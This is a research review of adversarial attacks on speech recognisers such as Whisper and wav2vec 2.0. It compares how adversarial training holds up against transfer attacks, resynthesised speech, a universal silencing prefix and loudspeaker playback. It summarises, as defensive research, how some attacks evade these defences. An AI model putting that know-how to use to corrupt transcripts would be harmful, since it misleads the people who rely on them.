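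In their survey, Huynh and colleagues warn that adversarial training may not be effective against unknown attacks, but they cite no experiment for this. They then present Sun and colleagues' 2018 FGSM training as a response to the problem, citing its 23% reduction in word error rate. That reduction was measured on noisy speech with no attacker, so it doesn't show whether the training works against attacks, known or unknown.

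*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* makes the firmer claim that adversarial training generalises poorly to attack algorithms and threat models absent from training, citing two earlier papers. In its own speaker recognition experiments, FGSM training with random ε gave some protection against an unseen L2 attack, but the attack still usually succeeded.

The same researchers also tried universal perturbations from another speaker network, each of which can work on many different recordings. The undefended network already resisted them, so the test couldn't show whether adversarial training helps.

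The term "unknown attack" covers very different situations. The attacker might use a new algorithm but keep to the same size limit, or compute the perturbation on a different model. Some attacks don't add a small perturbation to the waveform at all. The 2026 experiments let us look at these cases separately.

### Attacks computed on the public base model

Organisations often fine-tune a public recogniser such as Whisper on their own recordings and keep the new weights private. Nafez and colleagues tested how much protection this secrecy gives. Their attacker downloads the public base model and uses its gradients to compute an untargeted perturbation. The attacker then sends the perturbed recording to the private recogniser without having queried it before.

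Nafez and colleagues tested two encoder-decoder recognisers, Whisper Medium and Whisper Large v3 Turbo, and two that use CTC, wav2vec 2.0 XLSR and MMS-1B. They fine-tuned each one on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic from Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, and tested it on about four hours. The test attack took 50 steps and kept the SNR at 27 dB or higher. At 27 dB, the perturbation may be faintly audible in pauses. The training perturbations could be louder, down to an SNR of 22 dB.

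These are the average WERs over the 12 combinations of recogniser and language:

| Training | No attack | Attack computed on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Keeping the weights private gave almost no protection. Standard adversarial fine-tuning, which computes the perturbations on the current model, more than halved the WER under attack but raised the WER on unattacked speech by about four points. After this fine-tuning, the WER under attack ranged from 28.7% for MMS in Polish to 58.4% for Whisper Medium in Arabic. Nafez and colleagues' own method, TransferBreaker, had a lower WER on both attacked and unattacked speech.

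Adding ordinary training data hardly helped. Fine-tuning two of the recognisers on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30 lowered the WER under attack by four or five points, to about 82%. Fine-tuning improves a recogniser's accuracy but leaves most of the weaknesses it inherits from the base model.

The errors also differ between designs. A perturbation can make Whisper's decoder repeat itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the audio. In one example, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit thanking people for watching. Someone reading only the transcript would have no reason to suspect an attack. The CTC recognisers tended to break words into misspelt fragments, which are easier to notice.

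### Training against one source model

A defender who expects attacks computed on the base model can train on those attacks. Nafez and colleagues did this by computing the training perturbations on a frozen copy of the base model instead of the model being trained. For Whisper Medium in Polish, the WER under base-model attacks was 22.4%, compared with 44.0% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. The method also harmed ordinary accuracy less, with a WER of 11.0% instead of 12.9%.

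The protection largely disappeared when the attacker computed perturbations on a different model. The attacker knew the defence and built this surrogate by applying the defence to the base model, using audiobook recordings because the defender's data were private. These perturbations raised the WER from 22.4% to 57.6%.

The linear approximation helps to explain why. Standard adversarial training penalises ε times the L1 norm of the model's gradient. Training on base-model perturbations penalises a different quantity,

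ε × (g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + gₙsₙ),

where g₁ to gₙ are the slopes of the model in training and s₁ to sₙ are the signs of the base model's slopes. This sum can be zero even if the individual slopes are large, because positive and negative terms cancel.

The three-feature classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) can serve as a base model. At ε = 0.3, its FGSM perturbation is (−0.3, +0.3, −0.3). This perturbation would not change the score of a fine-tuned version with weights (2, 2.5, 0.5), because the changes from the three features, −0.6, +0.75 and −0.15, add up to zero. But the fine-tuned version would be more vulnerable to other perturbations. At the same ε, the worst one lowers its score by 1.5, compared with 1.05 for the base model.

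The next table gives average WERs for Whisper Medium, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS in Polish and Portuguese. In the last column, the attacker has full access to the defended recogniser, and its averages exclude MMS.

| Training | No attack | Base model | Attacker's surrogate | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | – | – |
| Base-model perturbations only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% | 65.6% |
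| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% | 57.6% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% | 57.8% |

Training only on base-model perturbations gave the best defence against the attack it was designed for and the worst against the other two. Standard adversarial fine-tuning did poorly against attacks from the base model, but its performance dropped much less when the attacker switched to a surrogate model.

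Hossen and Hei's audio CAPTCHA experiment and ensemble adversarial training for images, which also used perturbations from fixed networks, had a similar weakness.

TransferBreaker combines the two approaches. Half of its training perturbations come from the base model, and the other half come from a PGD attack that at first follows mainly the base model's gradient, then gradually gives more weight to the gradient of the model being trained. A further penalty keeps the encoder's output for an attacked recording close to the base model's output for the original.

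This preserved nearly all the protection against base-model attacks. But TransferBreaker beat standard adversarial fine-tuning by only 1.9 points against surrogate attacks, and the two were practically tied when the attacker had full access. Nafez and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the 1.9-point lead could be due to chance, but the 13.6-point lead against base-model attacks is too large to dismiss as chance.

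#### The algorithm mattered less than the source

Nafez and colleagues tried seven other attack algorithms on the base model, all with the same 27 dB limit. One took 1,000 steps, and others were designed to help perturbations transfer. On the Polish version of Whisper Medium trained with TransferBreaker, the seven attacks produced WERs between 22.5% and 26.0%, compared with 24.2% for the main attack. Generating the perturbations on the attacker's surrogate instead of the base model raised the WER to 44.1%.

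So the warning about unknown attacks doesn't apply to every new algorithm. In this experiment, a defence that worked against one attack generated from the base model also worked against others generated from the same model. Training with FGSM might not have given the same result, because training on a one-step attack can leave weaknesses that only a multi-step attack can exploit.

Attacks built on a surrogate that differed from the defended recogniser only in the random choices made during training gave a WER of 48.6%, compared with 57.5% for attacks with full access to the recogniser's own gradients. Full access did the most damage against every defence in the table, which is some evidence that gradient masking wasn't hiding weaknesses.

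For Whisper Medium, one pass through 30 hours of Polish speech took 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.91 hours with standard adversarial fine-tuning and 5.20 hours with TransferBreaker. FGSM would remove most of the extra time, but Nafez and colleagues didn't test whether it gives similar protection.

### Perturbations that don't transfer

Perturbations carry over easily from a base model to its fine-tuned versions, but they can fail completely between recognisers of different designs. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked live speech. Their system processes the first few seconds, uses a language model to predict the next words, and generates a perturbation for a three-second stretch that follows, with an SNR of 20 dB over that stretch.

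A perturbation generator trained on wav2vec 2.0 had less effect on recognisers that were not used in its training. With one second of listening and no delay, it raised the word error rate (WER) on wav2vec 2.0 from about 2% to 35.6%. WER reached 19.1% on HuBERT, another CTC recogniser with similar pretraining, but only 4.9% on Whisper-small, compared with about 4% for clean speech. Across tests with four versions of the attack and 12 timings, WER on Whisper never rose by more than about 1.5 points.

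Xie and colleagues suggest several reasons. Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to guess a damaged one, its log-mel input differs from the CTC models' raw waveform input, and its 30-second window usually includes clean speech on both sides of the perturbation. The recognisers differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which one matters.

None of these recognisers had adversarial training. A team that adversarially trained Whisper-small and then tested it with perturbations from wav2vec 2.0 would have measured a low WER and might have wrongly credited the training. A transfer test needs an undefended version of the same recogniser on which the perturbations succeed. Nafez and colleagues' experiment includes one, which had a WER of 92.6% under attack.

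### Speech resynthesised from altered features

The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* alters the features that WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, computes from a recording, and turns them back into audio with a vocoder. The size limit applies to the features, whose Euclidean length can change by at most a tenth. The attack uses fifty gradient steps to search for the alteration that makes the correct transcript least probable under the public Whisper-small model. It penalizes jittery features and excess high-frequency energy.

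The researchers tested this attack and five others on Whisper-small, using 999 recordings from LibriSpeech. In the table, "cross-entropy" means adversarial training with the usual loss, and the last column gives the range for three other kinds of adversarial training. All figures are word error rates.

| Attack | Undefended | Cross-entropy | Three other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 5.70–5.86% |
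| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% | 8.13–9.80% |
| FGSM repeated with momentum | 77.65% | 16.20% | 16.85–16.98% |
| The same, with variance tuning | 78.84% | 30.29% | 30.91–39.14% |
| SlothSpeech, a denial-of-service attack | 39.50% | 9.38% | 8.71–9.38% |
| Universal prefix | 99.52% | 6.11% | 5.94–6.09% |
| Resynthesised speech | 75.43% | 71.26% | 67.23–70.63% |

Adversarial training reduced the damage from every waveform attack but did almost nothing against resynthesised speech. Results were similar in Mandarin, where cross-entropy adversarial training cut the character error rate from 69.0% to 15.1% under PGD, but only from 72.3% to 66.6% under resynthesised speech.

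The likely reason is that the resynthesised audio falls outside the range of perturbations that adversarial training covers. The PGD attack could change each sample by at most 0.02 on the ±1 scale. A vocoder generates a new waveform with no such limit on how far its samples can be from the original. Two recordings can sound alike and still differ greatly sample by sample, for example if one starts a millisecond later.

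The altered speech remained easy to understand. Ten volunteers compared pairs of original and attacked recordings and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they transcribed the attacked recordings, their WER was 5.47%. On an automatic measure of quality, the resynthesised speech scored 3.53, the PGD examples 3.09, and the originals 3.71.

Resynthesis alone probably doesn't explain the high error rates. When the researchers removed the part of the objective that attacks the transcript, the resynthesised audio gave a WER of 6.6%, not far above the 4.75% for the originals. They don't report this control for the adversarially trained versions, which might handle vocoder output less well, but that seems unlikely to account for a WER of 71%.

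#### Attacks from the undefended model

The researchers computed all the perturbations on the undefended Whisper-small, so the figures for the adversarially trained versions are for transfer attacks. An attacker who had full access to those versions and used it well could only worsen the already poor 71.26% for resynthesised speech. The good result for PGD, 8.69%, may greatly overstate the protection against such an attacker.

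The other waveform attacks in the table support this suspicion. Repeated FGSM with momentum used the same ε as PGD but caused almost twice as many errors on the cross-entropy version. Variance tuning, which uses gradients from nearby points to make a perturbation less specific to one model, almost doubled the error rate again. The recogniser was still sensitive to waveform perturbations, but some transferred better than others. Nafez and colleagues' results for attacks with full access to the model also support this, since WERs stayed above 50% after adversarial fine-tuning, although their recognisers and languages were different.

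Resynthesised speech also transferred between model designs. Audio generated using Whisper-small gave a WER of 42.1% on an undefended wav2vec 2.0 recogniser and 39.8% on HuBERT. Xie and colleagues found almost no transfer in the opposite direction, from CTC recognisers to Whisper, but they used a different kind of attack and perturbed only three seconds of each recording. Together, the results suggest that the difference in design blocks some attacks but not others.

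#### Training on resynthesised speech

A defender could add resynthesised examples to the training data, but *Beyond Waveform Robustness* doesn't test this. Each example took about ten seconds to compute on one graphics card. At that rate, a single pass through the roughly 28,500 recordings in LibriSpeech's 100-hour training set would take about 80 hours.

A single gradient step in feature space would take much less computation. Qi and colleagues' WAPAT does something similar to improve accuracy, but it is unknown whether such training would help against resynthesised attacks.

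### The universal prefix

The universal prefix in the table is a 0.64-second sound that an attacker can add to the start of any recording. Its amplitude never exceeds 0.02. It makes Whisper immediately produce the token that marks the end of a transcript, so the output is empty and the WER is close to 100%.

Adversarial training almost completely stopped the prefix attack. On the cross-entropy version, the WER was 6.11% with the prefix and 5.72% without it. In Mandarin, the character error rate fell from 94.5% to 5.9%. Unlike an ordinary waveform perturbation, a prefix adds new sound before the speech and leaves the speech unchanged. If the training perturbations covered only the speech, this result is a clear exception to the warning that adversarial training doesn't protect against unknown attacks.

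A less flattering explanation is that the prefix was fragile to begin with. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* tests similar prefixes on two small English versions of Whisper, neither of them adversarially trained. A prefix computed on the larger version silenced that version on 94.8% of recordings but never silenced the smaller one. A prefix computed on the smaller version silenced that version on 80.4% of recordings but never silenced the larger one. These prefixes depend closely on one model's weights, which any fine-tuning changes.

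A simple filter that removes high frequencies before recognition was also nearly as effective as adversarial training. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, it reduced the WER from 99.52% to 7.52% without changing the recogniser. However, it left a WER of 39.2% under repeated FGSM with momentum, so it isn't a good general defence.

The English experiment lacks a version of Whisper-small fine-tuned on the same recordings without adversarial examples. Nafez and colleagues found that ordinary waveform perturbations still work after this kind of fine-tuning, but they didn't test prefixes. An attacker with full access could also compute a new prefix on the adversarially trained model, which would be a much harder test.

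### Loudspeakers, phone codecs and commercial services

Carlini and Wagner's 2018 examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker, but the resynthesised speech in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* still worked as an attack. Attacked versions of 100 English utterances by three speakers, played through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded with smartphones, had a WER of 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for the original utterances played and recorded in the same way.

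The test was small, with the phone facing the loudspeaker and the playback volume fixed. The researchers don't name the recogniser they used or report any result for an adversarially trained one. The attack also needs the finished recording in advance, so it is better suited to playing back prepared audio than to disrupting a live conversation. Xie and colleagues designed their attack for live speech but tested it only on digital files.

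#### Ordinary distortion

Nafez and colleagues tested TransferBreaker on two non-adversarial changes: babble (the sound of many people talking) at an SNR of 15 dB, and AMR-NB, a speech codec for telephone calls, at a low bit rate. The table gives the WERs for Polish.

| Recogniser and training | Unchanged | Babble | Phone codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Medium, ordinary | 9.6% | 12.9% | 17.8% |
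| Whisper Medium, TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0, ordinary | 12.2% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0, TransferBreaker | 16.8% | 20.7% | 25.1% |
| MMS, ordinary | 8.9% | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| MMS, TransferBreaker | 10.7% | 14.1% | 17.2% |

TransferBreaker made every recogniser worse on unchanged speech but lowered the WER in five of the six distorted conditions. This resembles the Aurora-4 results, where FGSM training helped most on the hardest recordings and slightly harmed recognition of noise-free speech. It is one of the few cases where the same training improved both resistance to attack and accuracy on distorted speech.

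The comparison does not include a recogniser fine-tuned on recordings with added noise or codec distortion, which would be a less compute-intensive way to prepare for these conditions. It also leaves out standard adversarial fine-tuning, so the benefit might come from TransferBreaker's extra penalty rather than from the adversarial examples.

#### Signal-processing attacks

An attacker can also use ordinary signal processing to mislead a recogniser. One way is to remove more and more of a recording's faintest frequency components, which listeners hardly notice, until the transcript is wrong. This doesn't need gradients or a surrogate model.

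Such a change may be within the range of adversarial training. If the removed components have a combined power 30 dB below the speech, the change to the waveform has an RMS amplitude of about 3% of the speech's. Nafez and colleagues' training allowed each sample to change by about 8% of the speech's RMS amplitude, so most of the change would fall within that limit.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee inside the box either, since WERs exceeded 50% when the attacker had full access to the model. Still, a change chosen without gradients is likely to do less harm than the worst perturbation of the same size. The codec results are mildly encouraging because compression also discards parts of the signal, but a codec, unlike the attack, isn't adjusted until the transcript fails. Neither Nafez and colleagues nor *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested adversarial training against an attack of this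 kind.

#### Commercial services

There is less evidence on commercial services. Huynh and colleagues mention that adversarial examples computed on DeepSpeech 2 with an attack called Houdini also worked on Google's voice system. Xie and colleagues cite later research that found targeted attacks unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers. Both findings could be right, because Houdini was untargeted and spoiling a transcript is easier than replacing it with a chosen phrase.

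Neither finding is about adversarial training. An outsider usually doesn't know how a company trained its recogniser and has no undefended version to compare it with. A successful attack would show that the recogniser is vulnerable, but a failed one could mean either that a defence worked or that the perturbation didn't transfer.
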